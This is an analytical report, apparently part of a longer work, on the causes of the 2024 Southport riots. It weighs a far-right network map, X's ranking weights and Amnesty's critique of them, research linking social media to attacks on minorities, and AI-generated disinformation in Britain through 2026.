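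Their data came from a long-running collection covering about 30 platforms. They studied communities, such as Telegram channels and Facebook pages. Experts classed a community as a hate community if at least two of its latest twenty posts contained hateful or extremist material, under a definition based on the FBI's. Whenever a hate community posted a link to another community, the researchers drew an arrow from the first to the second. They combined all the arrows from 2020 until just before the riots.

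The map's three national hubs are the channels of Collett, the group's deputy leader and the organisation itself. Around them are 20 regional and city chapters, half of them on Telegram. The chapters passed material up to the hubs, which had links to far-right groups in Scandinavia and the United States and to communities concerned with vaccines or election fraud. The researchers then removed ten communities from the map, one after another. The network stayed about as connected when they picked the ten at random, but when they removed national Patriotic Alternative channels, the largest connected group shrank and the average route between communities grew longer. They concluded that authorities who want to disrupt such a network need to know its structure first.

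The map is good evidence that the means of spreading a call to riot existed before July 2024, but it does not show whether the rioters used them. An arrow shows that someone shared a link, not how many people followed it, and the study did not compare cities that rioted with cities that did not. The map would look the same if the murders had never happened. The result of the removal test is not very surprising, since almost any network built around a few hubs breaks up without them. The most concrete connection between the network and the riots is a neo-Nazi known as "Mr AG", who gave rioters advice on arson and took part in a chat group linked to Patriotic Alternative's official channel.

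Verma and colleagues say they did not try to measure how far online behaviour caused the riots, and they rely on Ofcom's letter for the claim that social media played a significant part. They write that Ofcom's investigation suggests far-right groups used social media strategically to set off the riots, but Dawes's letter does not mention far-right groups. The simultaneous start they set out to explain may also be less of a puzzle than they thought, because the riots spread over several days after Southport, and anybody could watch the earlier ones on the news and decide to start one where they lived.

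### Would it have happened anyway?

The false claim about a Muslim immigrant appeared more than a day before the Southport riot, and longer before every later riot. The police correction was also out several hours before the violence began. The riots in other towns came after the Southport riot as well, and those from Friday onwards came after the attacker's real name was made public.

The evidence that people believed the false story is strongest for those who promoted the first protest, since they repeated it in their own publicity. The anti-Muslim chants outside the mosque are also consistent with belief in the story, though hostility to Islam in that crowd no doubt predated Monday. There is much less evidence about people in other towns, and what the interviewed children said mostly suggests other motives.

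It is much harder to say whether there would have been riots without the false story. The main reason to think the story mattered is that the crowd went to a mosque on the first night. If everyone had known on Monday afternoon that the attacker was a teenager from a Rwandan family and not a Muslim, an angry crowd might still have gathered, but it would have had less reason to go there. The main reason for doubt is that the riots continued after the court had published the truth, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because some people rejected the truth and because a riot creates new grievances, such as the arrests of friends, which last longer than the rumour. Still, rioters who chanted "stop the boats" were making a demand that did not depend on who attacked the dance class, and some of the same organisers could have made nearly as much use of a true report that the killer was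 the son of immigrants.

A rumour from the day before the Southport attack gives a partial comparison. People on social media falsely claimed that Somalis were the suspects in the killing of Anita Rose, a 57-year-old woman, in Suffolk. Europe Invasion and the co-leader of the far-right party Britain First both spread the claim. The country had the same economy, asylum policy and Telegram groups as it did a day later, but no wave of riots followed. A false story about foreigners was therefore not enough by itself, even when well-practised accounts spread it. The murder of three small girls also made a difference. The comparison does not show what the murders would have led to without the lies about them, and there was no town in the week after Southport where those lies were absent.

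## X's ranking system and the effect of online exposure on violence

Hashtags may not be the only reason the UPUK News post about the Southport attacker spread so widely. X's ranking software, which picks the posts in the "For You" feed that users see by default, may also have promoted it. Whether seeing such a false story makes people more likely to commit violence is a separate question, and the best studies of it concern other platforms.

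### How an engagement-ranked feed chooses posts

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An engagement-ranked feed shows the posts that the user is most likely to react to, including posts by strangers. In March 2023 Twitter, which became X that July, published much of the code for its ranked feed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* as a standard system of the kind most large platforms use. Each time someone opened the app, the software did roughly the following:

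1. It gathered up to about 1,500 posts, some from accounts the user followed and some from strangers, such as posts that were popular in the user's wider network.
2. For each post, a neural network, which is a program that learns patterns from past data, estimated the probability that this user would like it, repost it, reply to it, report it and so on. There were ten of these predictions.
3. It multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results to get a score.
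4. It adjusted some scores, for example by raising those of authors who paid for a subscription, and sorted the posts.
5. It filtered out posts that it had identified as breaking the platform's rules.

In the published formula, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author answered had a weight of 75. Signs of dislike, such as muting the author, had a weight of −74, and a report to the moderators −369.

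This can raise the ranking of a post that people are arguing about. In a hypothetical case, on the evening after an attack, the software could show the same user two posts. One is a police statement, and the other is a stranger's post blaming migrants, with people arguing in the replies.

| Action | Weight | Police statement: chance | Points | Disputed post: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
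| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1 | 5% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 8% | 1.080 |
| Total | | | 0.285 | | 1.135 |

The disputed post gets four times the score, even though the user is less likely to like or repost it. The formula has a single weight for replies, so someone who would reply "this is false" raises the score as much as someone who would reply in agreement. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that the user replies and the author answers, the post gains another 1.5 points, more than all its other points together. A higher score puts the post in front of more people, some of whom join the argument, and the software then has more evidence that people reply to the post.

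According to Twitter's documentation, which the *Engagement Weight Calculator* quotes, engineers originally set the weights so that each kind of action would contribute about equally to the score on average. People reply much less often than they like, so replies have a larger weight but do not dominate every score. In the police statement's column, a 1 per cent chance of a reply adds only slightly more than a 20 per cent chance of a like. The weighting benefits posts with an unusually high chance of a reply, which are likely to include posts arguing over who killed three children.

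The negative weights can lower a post's rank just as easily. A 1.2 per cent chance that the user will mute the stranger or hide the post would push it below the police statement, as would a one in 400 chance that the user will report it. But the software estimates these chances separately for each user. Someone who already believes that migrants are to blame is unlikely to do any of these things, so the post could disappear from the feeds of people who would object to it and stay near the top for people inclined to believe it.

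### Amnesty's reading of the code

A year after the riots, and a month after a parliamentary committee reported on social media algorithms, the human rights organisation Amnesty International published a technical analysis of the 2023 code. The analysis, *UK* (2025), concluded that X had "played a central role" in spreading the false stories that fuelled the violence. It argued that the system's top priority was "conversation", regardless of the subject. Apart from the separate filters for rule-breaking, it found nothing in the ranking code that checked whether a post was false or harmful before promoting it.

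X's ranking code also boosted paying accounts. It multiplied a subscriber's score by about four when ranking posts for the subscriber's followers, and by about two for everyone else. The blue tick had once meant that Twitter had verified the holder's identity, but by the summer of 2024 a user could buy one if their account had a display name, a picture, a confirmed phone number and some recent activity. Twitter had banned Tommy Robinson and the influencer Andrew Tate before Elon Musk bought the company, but both were now back and had blue ticks. Tate posted a video claiming that the attacker was an "undocumented migrant" who had "arrived on a boat".

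The finding that the ranking code did not check for truth seems sound, and nobody has produced evidence against it. Some of Amnesty's other claims go further than the formula supports. Its analysis treats a reply as worth 26 times as much as a like (the weights give 27) and one thread of replies as worth dozens of reshares. But the weights multiply the predicted chance that a single user will act, not the number of people who have already acted. Amnesty also argued that the penalty for reports depends on users reporting a post, which usually happens after it has gone viral. In the formula, the penalty applies to the predicted chance of a report, so it could hold back a post that nobody has reported yet. It is unclear how often this would happen with a new rumour, because the software would have to predict that users would report it.

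Narayanan pointed out that doubling the score of a subscriber's post does not double its reach, and that the boost's real effect could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the user and the post. A higher score adds a viewer if the post would otherwise have just missed that person's feed, but adds nothing if the post was already at the top. Only X could measure the average effect.

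In addition to the code, Amnesty examined view counts. It looked at 292 posts and reposts from Robinson's account between 3 and 8 August 2024 and found that 15 per cent had more than a million views, though he had about 900,000 followers. His posts received over 580 million views in the two weeks after the attack. Lucy Connolly, who had fewer than 9,000 followers, wrote that people should set fire to hotels full of asylum seekers. Her post received 310,000 views, and X initially decided that it did not break its rules. She was later sentenced to 31 months in prison. These posts clearly reached far more people than followed the two accounts. But the view counts do not show how much of that reach came from X's ranking system, because X counts a view the same way whether its software recommended the post or a friend reposted it. Amnesty acknowledges that resharing and heavier use of X during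 the crisis could also have raised the numbers.

Lopes Buarque (2026) and a colleague tried to measure the ranking system's effect more directly in *The X factor*. They collected every post that two accounts with blue ticks published between 4 July and 4 August 2024. One account belonged to a far-right British party, and the other was among the first to share false information about the Southport attacker. They compared each post's views with its likes, shares and comments, and estimated that X amplified posts picturing racist conspiracy theories about 30 per cent more than other content. This comparison is a better way to estimate the effect of ranking than counting views alone, but the study covers only two accounts, and a link from a popular website or a repost by someone with a large following could also have raised the views of those posts.

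The most serious difficulty is that the published code was not the system that ran during the riots. Twitter released it 16 months before the Southport attack, and weights change quickly. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by a research centre at New York University, cites an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 reposts, twice the figure in the table that Amnesty used. The release also left out the trained models, the data behind them and most of the software that detects rule-breaking. X has since restricted the access researchers used to collect posts. Amnesty concedes that outsiders cannot fully reconstruct how X ranked posts during the riots. Its analysis is good evidence that the system was liable to promote posts like those about Ali Al-Shakati, but nobody can work out from it how many of the 27 million impressions were due to ranking. Amnesty would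 have needed that estimate, or something close to it, to call X's role "central".

Amnesty wrote to X on 18 July 2025 and asked, among other things, whether the company had lowered the false name in its rankings or made it harder to share. X did not answer. *How Musk's X fuelled racist targeting of Muslims and migrants* (Stavrou, 2025) quotes a statement that an X spokesperson gave the Independent after Amnesty published its analysis. The spokesperson said that X's safety teams used machine learning and human reviewers to act against rule-breaking posts "before they are able to impact the safety of our platform". The spokesperson also mentioned Community Notes, a feature through which users add context to misleading posts, and X's policies on violent speech, hateful conduct and manipulated media. None of these policies obviously covers posting a false name for a murderer. The spokesperson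 did not dispute Amnesty's account of the code or discuss ranking.

### How X ranks posts now

X has since rebuilt the system. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code X published in January 2026 uses a type of neural network adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the working weights and the code for its filters on 13 August 2026.

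The basic procedure is the same. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the new code, describes a system that gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. It makes about sixty predictions for each post instead of ten, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. A like had the same weight as in 2023, but a reply's weight had fallen from 13.5 to 5, and copying a post's link had a weight of 20. Using the new weights for likes and replies and leaving out reposts, the disputed post in the invented example scores 2.8 times as much as the police statement, compared with 4.7 times under the old weights.

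After computing the sum, the software multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75 and lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author. It can also lift one little-seen post from a small account to about the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a user's feed, to test whether people like it. This gives newcomers a chance to find an audience, and could do the same for the first person to post a rumour, who may well be unknown, as at Southport.

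X changes these settings every few weeks. Mick has tracked each release in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* with help from the chatbot Claude. The weight on the prediction that a user will mark a post "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 after 24 November, and a like is now worth 0.708. In November X also introduced labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, predicted replies do not count when it ranks a post with the reply label, which would remove most of the disputed post's points. Mick thinks this rule is probably already active but could not confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. Even if it is active, it may not apply to a rumour, because a false report about a killer can start an argument without an obvious request for replies such as "Reply if you agree".

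The published weights are now much more recent than those Amnesty had, but outsiders still have to trust that X uses them. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite third parties to check that the live system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That check would resolve one of Amnesty's difficulties, but it would not establish what the software did in August 2024 or which posts it showed people in Rotherham.

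### What the ranked feed shows people

Researchers can also study a ranking system without its code, by comparing the posts it selects with those a chronological feed would have shown. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten posts the ranking chose for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then went through all the posts in random order and reported what they thought the author was feeling, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

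The researchers measured the differences in standard deviations, which reflect how much the ratings of posts in the chronological feed vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average ranked post was angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological ones.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expresses, all posts | +0.47 |
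| Anger the author expresses, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with a platform's claim that ranking gives people what they want. Users were less keen to see the political posts that the software picked than those in the chronological feed, although Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the ranked version. The political posts that the software picked also made users angrier.

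The study's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, and its data come from a single point in time. Ranking also influences which accounts people follow and what they write, so it affected the chronological feed too, and the study may understate its effects. Participants rated anger and hostility, not accuracy, so the results do not show whether ranking promoted false posts more than true ones. They do make it more plausible that the angry posts of July 2024 did well because of the ranking.

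Testing whether weeks of this feed change people requires an experiment. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters of the participants had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both turning the ranking on and turning it off.

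Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on X's chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. An index of all the questions about policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological feed had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

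Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. Users on the ranked feed started following conservative activists, and those who left it kept following the accounts they had found there. This might explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the ranking off, found no political effects. But the two groups in the X experiment had initially chosen different feeds and may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

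Some participants also let the researchers record the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. On average, posts in the ranked feed had about five times as many comments as those in the chronological feed, nearly five times as many likes and four times as many reposts. Because likes and reposts were also higher, the extra comments don't prove that the system favoured arguments. Even in the year when a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, the software mostly picked popular posts of every kind. This fits the engineers' explanation of the weights much better than it fits the claim that "conversation" came first.

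Another result may be more important for Southport. News organisations accounted for 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11 per cent in the ranked one, while political activists accounted for 21.5 and 27 per cent respectively. Many people get police corrections through news organisations, so if X ranked posts similarly in Britain in July 2024, the statement that Ali Al-Shakati was not the attacker was at a disadvantage however convincing it was. But the experiment took place in another country and in ordinary weeks, and a big news story may rank differently in the hours after it breaks.

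### Does exposure lead to violence?

A shift of a few percentage points in opinions about immigration is very different from an attack on a mosque. Researchers could not randomly expose people to hatred to see whether they became violent, and simple comparisons are misleading because a shocking crime can produce both angry posts and crowds. Economists have therefore turned to natural experiments.

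The best-known one comes from Germany, where more than a million people sought asylum in 2015 and 2016. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), studied 3,335 attacks on refugees over about two years. They measured hostility online, week by week, by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a party of the far right. They then estimated how many people in each town used Facebook. In simplified form, their equation was

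attacks in a town in a given week = β × (posts that week × Facebook users in that town) + town effect + week effect

The town effect controls for lasting differences between places, such as poverty or a strong far-right scene. The week effect controls for events that affected the whole country, such as a terrorist attack. With these controlled for, β measures whether attacks rose more in towns with many Facebook users in weeks with many hostile posts.

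Suppose, with invented numbers, that in quiet weeks there is one attack per 100 towns where few people use Facebook and two per 100 where many do. In weeks with many hostile posts, the figures are two and five. Both groups of towns saw the same news, which seems to have added one attack per 100 towns. In the towns with many users, attacks rose by three per 100, two more than the news seems to explain.

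Facebook might explain the extra attacks, or people in those towns might react more strongly to news about refugees for some other reason. To tell these apart, Müller and Schwarz looked at Facebook and local internet outages. The extra attacks disappeared during the outages. Because an outage does not change who lives in a town or what is on television, Facebook is the likely reason for them. AfD posts on subjects other than refugees were not linked to attacks, and the link for posts about refugees was weaker when other big stories drew people's attention.

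The study became famous in 2018, when the New York Times reported from an early version that attacks were about 50 per cent more common where Facebook use per person was one standard deviation above the national average. Critics questioned how the researchers had measured use. Facebook does not publish its number of users by town, so Müller and Schwarz estimated use from where people who interacted with particular pages lived, including the page for Nutella, a chocolate spread. These people may be a reasonable sample of Facebook users, but not a precise one. The 50 per cent figure also compares towns with one another, so other differences between the towns could explain it. The evidence from the breakdowns is better protected against this problem, but it is limited too. There were few big breakdowns, and the 3,335 attacks were spread over thousands of towns and about a hundred weeks. Nearly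 every town had no attack in nearly every week, so a small number of incidents can affect the result.

In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov, Ruben Enikolopov and Maria Petrova studied Russia, using a different source of chance variation. Russia's largest social network, VKontakte (VK), began in 2006 among students at St Petersburg State University, where its founder, Pavel Durov, had studied. The first users invited friends from home, so VK spread sooner in cities that happened to have sent many students to the university in Durov's years. It kept its lead there because people join the network that their friends use. The economists compared these cities with others that had sent similar numbers a few years earlier or later. Both groups of cities should have the same general ties to St Petersburg, so the difference in timing is close to random.

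Cities with more VK users had more ethnic hate crimes, but only where nationalism was already strong before VK existed, as measured by votes for a nationalist party in 2003. The effect was larger for crimes committed by several people together, which suggests that VK helped people who shared a hatred find one another. A survey that let people express xenophobic views without individually admitting to them indicated that VK had also persuaded some users of such views, mainly the young and the less educated.

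Monitors who collect reports of hate crimes may hear about more of them in cities where more people are online, so the network could appear to cause crimes that it only made visible. But better reporting should raise the count in every well-connected city, and the economists found no increase where nationalism had been weak. It is harder to rule out that students who came home from St Petersburg in those years may have changed their cities in other ways.

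The two studies covered different countries and platforms and relied on different accidents, but both indicate that social media can increase attacks on minorities. The Russian result is also relevant to the disagreement between Ofcom and the police inspectors over the causes of the English riots. If online networks raise violence mainly where hostility is already strong, the inspectors could be right that local conditions determined where people rioted, and Ofcom could be right that online activity contributed.

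Neither study measured the effect of a single rumour. Müller and Schwarz estimated the average effect of two years of posts, most of which were probably opinions or selective accounts of real events. When Facebook went down, people lost the rumours along with the corrections, the private groups and the messages arranging where to meet, so the result does not show which of these was important. The Russian study compares cities whose numbers of users differed for years, so it is even less informative about the effect of one evening's news.

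They did not study riots either. Most hate crimes involve one attacker or a few, whereas a riot needs a crowd, and people often join because others already have. A small increase in the number of people willing to act might therefore have no effect in one town and set off a riot in another. Riots are also too rare to study with this kind of statistical analysis.

Nobody has yet shown that ranking posts by engagement, instead of by time, leads to more violence. The experiments on X by Milli and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues isolated the effect of ranking, but they measured feelings and opinions. The economists measured violence, but a breakdown or a missing network removes the whole platform, not just its ranking. It is reasonable to suspect that ranking increases violence, since ranked feeds contain more anger and more exposure seems to produce more attacks. But the evidence on anger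 comes from American political posts in 2023, the evidence on attacks comes from Germany and Russia years earlier, and the size of the combined effect is unknown.

X could help establish whether its ranking system contributes to violence. It has records of which posts its software recommended, to whom and when, so it could compare towns where the ranking happened to promote a false claim heavily with similar towns where it did not. It could also run experiments. JOPR found a mechanism in the 2026 code that sorts each pairing of a post and a viewer into one of 100 groups, so that X can withhold posts from a fixed percentage of pairings, set to zero by default. To study riots, X would have to withhold a claim from whole towns, because people who never saw the post could still hear about it from a neighbour.

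## AI-made material in Britain, 2024 to 2026

The false story about the Southport attacker spread mostly as text. People also shared AI-made pictures and songs that summer, and some later accounts describe these as the cause of the violence. The London School of Economics, for example, titled a short video featuring Lopes Buarque *How fake AI images sparked the Southport riots* (2025). That title can be right only if the images reached people before the evening of 30 July 2024, when a crowd attacked the Southport mosque.

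### AI material in the 2024 riots

At least one AI-generated picture was online before the riots began. The Guardian reported on 2 August that the X account Europe Invasion had posted it less than three hours after the stabbings. It showed bearded men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, one of them waving a knife, behind a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt. The same account called the attacker a "Muslim immigrant" that afternoon. The picture had about 900,000 views by the time of the report. Krusch (2024), in *Fomenting Civil War?*, recorded more views for a text post alleging that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant. That post had 6.8 million by 8 August, though some of those probably came after the riots had started.

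The picture contained no information about Southport. It did not identify an attacker, a street or a time, and few people can have mistaken it for a photograph. People who had read the claim that a Muslim migrant killed the girls did not need the picture to be angry at the mosque, and the picture alone would not have shown anyone where to go. It may still have made some people angrier.

Other AI material is harder to date. Stockwell describes AI-generated songs that called on people to "hunt down" groups associated with the attacker, and pictures of white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatured Muslims, but gives no dates or view counts. The songs refer to the attack, so they must have come after it, but they could have come before or after the first riot. The Guardian also mentioned that an anti-immigration Facebook group used an AI picture of a large crowd at the Cenotaph in Middlesbrough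 to encourage people to attend a rally there. The picture was circulating by 2 August, and Middlesbrough's riot took place on 4 August. It may have drawn more people onto the streets than the picture of the man with the knife, because people are more willing to turn up if they expect a crowd. However, the group could have announced the rally's place and time without AI.

Channel3 Now's article also came before the first riot. Stockwell calls the site an AI-driven news aggregator and the original publisher of the false information. But the false name appeared on X first, and nobody has shown that AI wrote the article.

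Some of the misleading pictures did not involve AI. One X user pasted the false name into what looked like a Guardian headline, in a font that did not match. People also shared a picture of men with knives. According to Full Fact's *Picture of men with knives is unrelated to recent riots*, it showed guests at a Yemeni wedding in Birmingham that June, some holding ceremonial daggers. Later in the unrest, a post with more than 2.5 million views used a TikTok video of counter-protesters to claim that their protest was staged.

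| Item | Made with AI? | Timing against the first riot | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a knife behind a crying child | Yes | Day before | 900,000 views by 2 August |
| Channel3 Now article | Suspected | Day before | Nearly 2 million views of posts linking to it |
| Crowd at the Middlesbrough Cenotaph | Yes | Unclear, but by 2 August | Unknown |
| "Hunt down" songs | Yes | Unclear | Unknown |
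| White men chasing Muslims | Yes | Unclear | Unknown |
| Wedding guests with daggers | No | After | Unknown |

This evidence does not support the claim that AI-made material "sparked" the riots. One AI picture appeared early and reached a fairly large audience, but written claims reached far more people and gave them a reason to attack a mosque.

### The Turing Institute's research on crises

Southport is the earliest of the 15 or more crises in the Alan Turing Institute's count. Stockwell, who works at its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, groups the AI threats by stage. People use generative AI to make false evidence or inflammatory material. AI-powered news sites turn trending posts into polished articles, which networks of fake accounts can spread. When users ask about a live event, chatbots search the web, find those posts and articles, and repeat them. An early error can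 seem more credible at each stage, much as the wrong name at Bondi Junction did when a broadcaster repeated it.

After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025, for instance, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network shared a deepfake that appeared to show a survivor staging his injuries. The deepfake had more than 10 million views. During the conflict between India and Pakistan that year, Grok misidentified old footage of an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. Apart from Southport, none of Stockwell's examples involves a crowd that turned violent because of AI material. The institute's count is therefore better evidence of how often AI falsehoods appear in crises than of how often they lead to violence.

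Stockwell also describes AI tools that could help. After Southport, the Social Media Analytics and Reporting Tool (SMART) showed how quickly the false information had spread and where in Britain it was concentrated. Stockwell does not report a comparison of those places with the towns that rioted, which would be a useful test of whether the rumour mattered. A chatbot called DebunkBot argues with people who believe conspiracy theories. In a test with 2,000 believers, it reduced their confidence by 20 per cent, and some of the reductions lasted up to two months. It would probably do worse an hour after a stabbing, when it would have few established facts to use.

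### Which AI falsehoods could do harm

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, covers the period after the riots. It collects 112 fact checks mentioning a possible role for AI that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. Such checks made up 24 per cent of Full Fact's output in those months, three times the share a year earlier.

The study's first author, Peter Cunliffe-Jones, had previously developed a model for judging whether a false claim could cause harm. The researchers asked four questions about each item, in order, and set the item aside at the first "no".

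| Question | Items set aside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim false in substance, and not just in a detail? | 17 | A fake picture of Venezuela's president in American custody, when American forces really had detained him |
| Would acting on it have serious consequences? | 19 | A sports car that supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Do enough people believe it? | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, which commenters recognised as fake |
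| Can the believers act on it, and might they want to? | 6 | A hurricane video that mostly convinced people outside the storm's path |

The remaining 46 items, or 41 per cent, had the potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as financial loss, illness or unrest. For each one, the model also required earlier research showing that similar claims had done similar harm. The researchers classed 94 of the 112 items as substantively false and 18 as only narrowly inaccurate. They do not explain why 17 items, rather than 18, dropped out at the first question.

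The low figure in the last row is misleading because of the order of the questions. Only six items failed on capacity or motivation, but 60 others had already been ruled out. The third question is the hardest to answer well. In the cruise ship case, the researchers relied on the comments, and people who write "fake" under a video may not be typical of the 1.8 million who saw it.

Large audiences did not reliably indicate danger. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or no potential for specific harm.

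The 41 per cent figure does not apply to AI content in general, because fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading widely, affect people's lives or have drawn complaints from Facebook users. They also tend to publish when they can show that a claim is false. AI may not have made all 112 items. Full Fact was certain that it made 33 of them and almost certain about 13 more. For the other 66, Full Fact used weaker words or did not assess the likelihood, and some of the fake voices may be human impersonations. Above all, "potential" means that the conditions for harm were present. The researchers did not observe the harm, and they say that proving it would take further work.

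Eight items could build hostility towards Muslims or migrants by falsely showing them behaving badly or the authorities favouring them. In one, a teacher told British children to bow and chant "Allahu Akbar". The researchers thought only two items in the collection could trigger violence or be used to justify it. One was a picture of an attack on a hospital, and the other showed men destroying migrants' boats.

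### The axe mob and the boat slashers

On 15 February 2025 someone stabbed a 16-year-old boy in Bordesley Green, a district of Birmingham. His family and others close to him gathered at the hospital, worried and upset. West Midlands Police then said it was investigating reports of disorder at a hospital and of people raiding ambulances. By 17 February X users were sharing a picture of hooded, masked men, some carrying axes, in a doorway with smashed glass. According to Soch Fact Check, one user captioned it with the claim that a "migrant mob" had stormed the emergency department and that staff had barricaded themselves in. Elon Musk shared a post with the picture and asked what had happened. The picture had more than 1.7 million views.

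That same day the police said no disorder had occurred at any hospital in the city. They had checked with officers who attended, ambulance officials and the hospital staff on duty. Full Fact's *Image of masked men carrying axes is not a real photo* (2025) records that Google found its invisible watermark in the picture and that one of the men seemed to have six fingers.

The study rated the picture as dangerous because it caused outrage and a sense of threat from outsiders. It cites mob killings in India in 2018 that followed false messages on WhatsApp, and the English riots of 2024. The English comparison is weaker, since it is still unclear how much the false story contributed to those riots. Birmingham had no riot in February 2025. The police denial may have helped prevent one, but the boy had also survived, and police had arrested a teenager on suspicion of attempted murder.

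The word "migrant" came from the caption. Masks hid the men's faces, and other users posted the same picture with captions about "thugs" or "masked men". AI produced a picture that fitted the rumour exactly. Without it, somebody who wanted such a picture would have needed an old photograph, which others might recognise, or skill with Photoshop. Still, the 2011 rumour of an attack on Birmingham Children's Hospital spread through ordinary tweets, so people can believe such a rumour without AI.

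The boat pictures, from January 2026, showed men in balaclavas slashing dinghies on a beach while fires burned behind them, and the captions called the men "British vigilantes". Some British groups did travel to France to destroy boats, according to Full Fact's *Fake pictures of ‘British vigilantes’ slashing small boats shared online*. France banned ten activists in one such group, Raise the Colours, which says it does not support violence. One post put a fake picture next to a real image of the group's activists digging up a hidden boat engine.

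The researchers thought these pictures could justify similar attacks. Viewers who already approve of what the activists do may see violence as more normal if the pictures seem to prove that others have gone further. Full Fact judged the pictures only "very likely" to be AI, so one of the study's two possible triggers is not among the 33 certain cases.

### Triggers and the slow build-up of hostility

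The study distinguishes the trigger of a riot from the slower build-up of hostility over months or years, as people repeatedly see material that presents a group as dangerous or unfairly favoured. A trigger has to be believed while people are still deciding whether to go out, and the police can sometimes refute it. The hospital picture was a possible trigger because its effect depended on this timing, whereas the fake teacher could add to hostility at any time.

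Material can build hostility without being believed literally. In June 2025 Tommy Robinson reposted an AI video of "London in 2050", which got over half a million views, Digital Journal reports. One viewer replied that Europe "is doomed". Fact-checkers can do little about a video like this, because it is a prediction and nobody takes it for news footage.

Other images recur without an event to prompt them. Radio Free Asia's *Media Watch* reported that a picture that appeared to show British police kneeling before Muslims was circulating on X in late August 2024, about two weeks after the riots had died down. The study includes a similar AI picture from June 2025, with almost 160,000 views and the caption "Only traitors bow to Invaders". Because each correction applies to one picture, people can go on believing that the police submit to Muslims even after every picture has been corrected.

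There is good experimental evidence that people find a claim more believable after encountering it several times. It is much less clear that years of such material make people violent, because long-term studies of people's attitudes are rare and difficult. The idea of a slow build-up is also hard to disprove, since any riot that follows years of hostile posts will seem to fit it. A fair test would have to compare how people with different amounts of past exposure respond to the same event.

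### Making hostility for money

Many of the people who make this material live abroad and do it for money. In May 2026 the BBC and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) traced a wave of anti-immigration AI videos to fakers overseas. TBIJ described one of the producers that month, a devout Muslim in Pakistan who published AI-generated attacks on Islam for British audiences. He looked for topics that did well, fed them into Grok and Google's image generator Whisk, and posted the results on Facebook and Instagram. He said he earned about $1,500 a month. One clip, which looked more like a glitchy video game than real footage, showed the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, in Islamic clothing, praising "violent Muslim immigrants". Stockwell, whom TBIJ interviewed, calls this business a "shadow influencer" economy.

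Six months earlier, ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025), an investigation with TBIJ, had described a larger operation of 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups run from Sri Lanka. Between them, they had 1.6 million followers and members. The pages used patriotic British names and made-up British addresses, but misspelled "follow" as "fallow" in their appeals to readers. One page, which had previously belonged to a Mexican church, switched to AI-generated material about migrants.

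Geeth Sooriyapura, the man behind the Sri Lankan network, told TBIJ that he targeted "old people" because "they are the ones who don't like immigrants", according to DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026). Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports that he claims to have earned $300,000 from his pages. He also sold online training, in which he showed students how to use ChatGPT to find trending topics and claimed that AI-generated reels went viral up to ten times faster than other content.

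AI makes this work easier, especially for someone who writes poor English and has never been to Britain, but real events can be at least as good for business as invented ones. The network's most successful post, with 8.3 million views, showed pictures from a real march that Robinson organised in London in September 2025. Its most popular AI image, of soldiers on the cliffs of Dover, got 123,000 likes.

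### Protests that never took place

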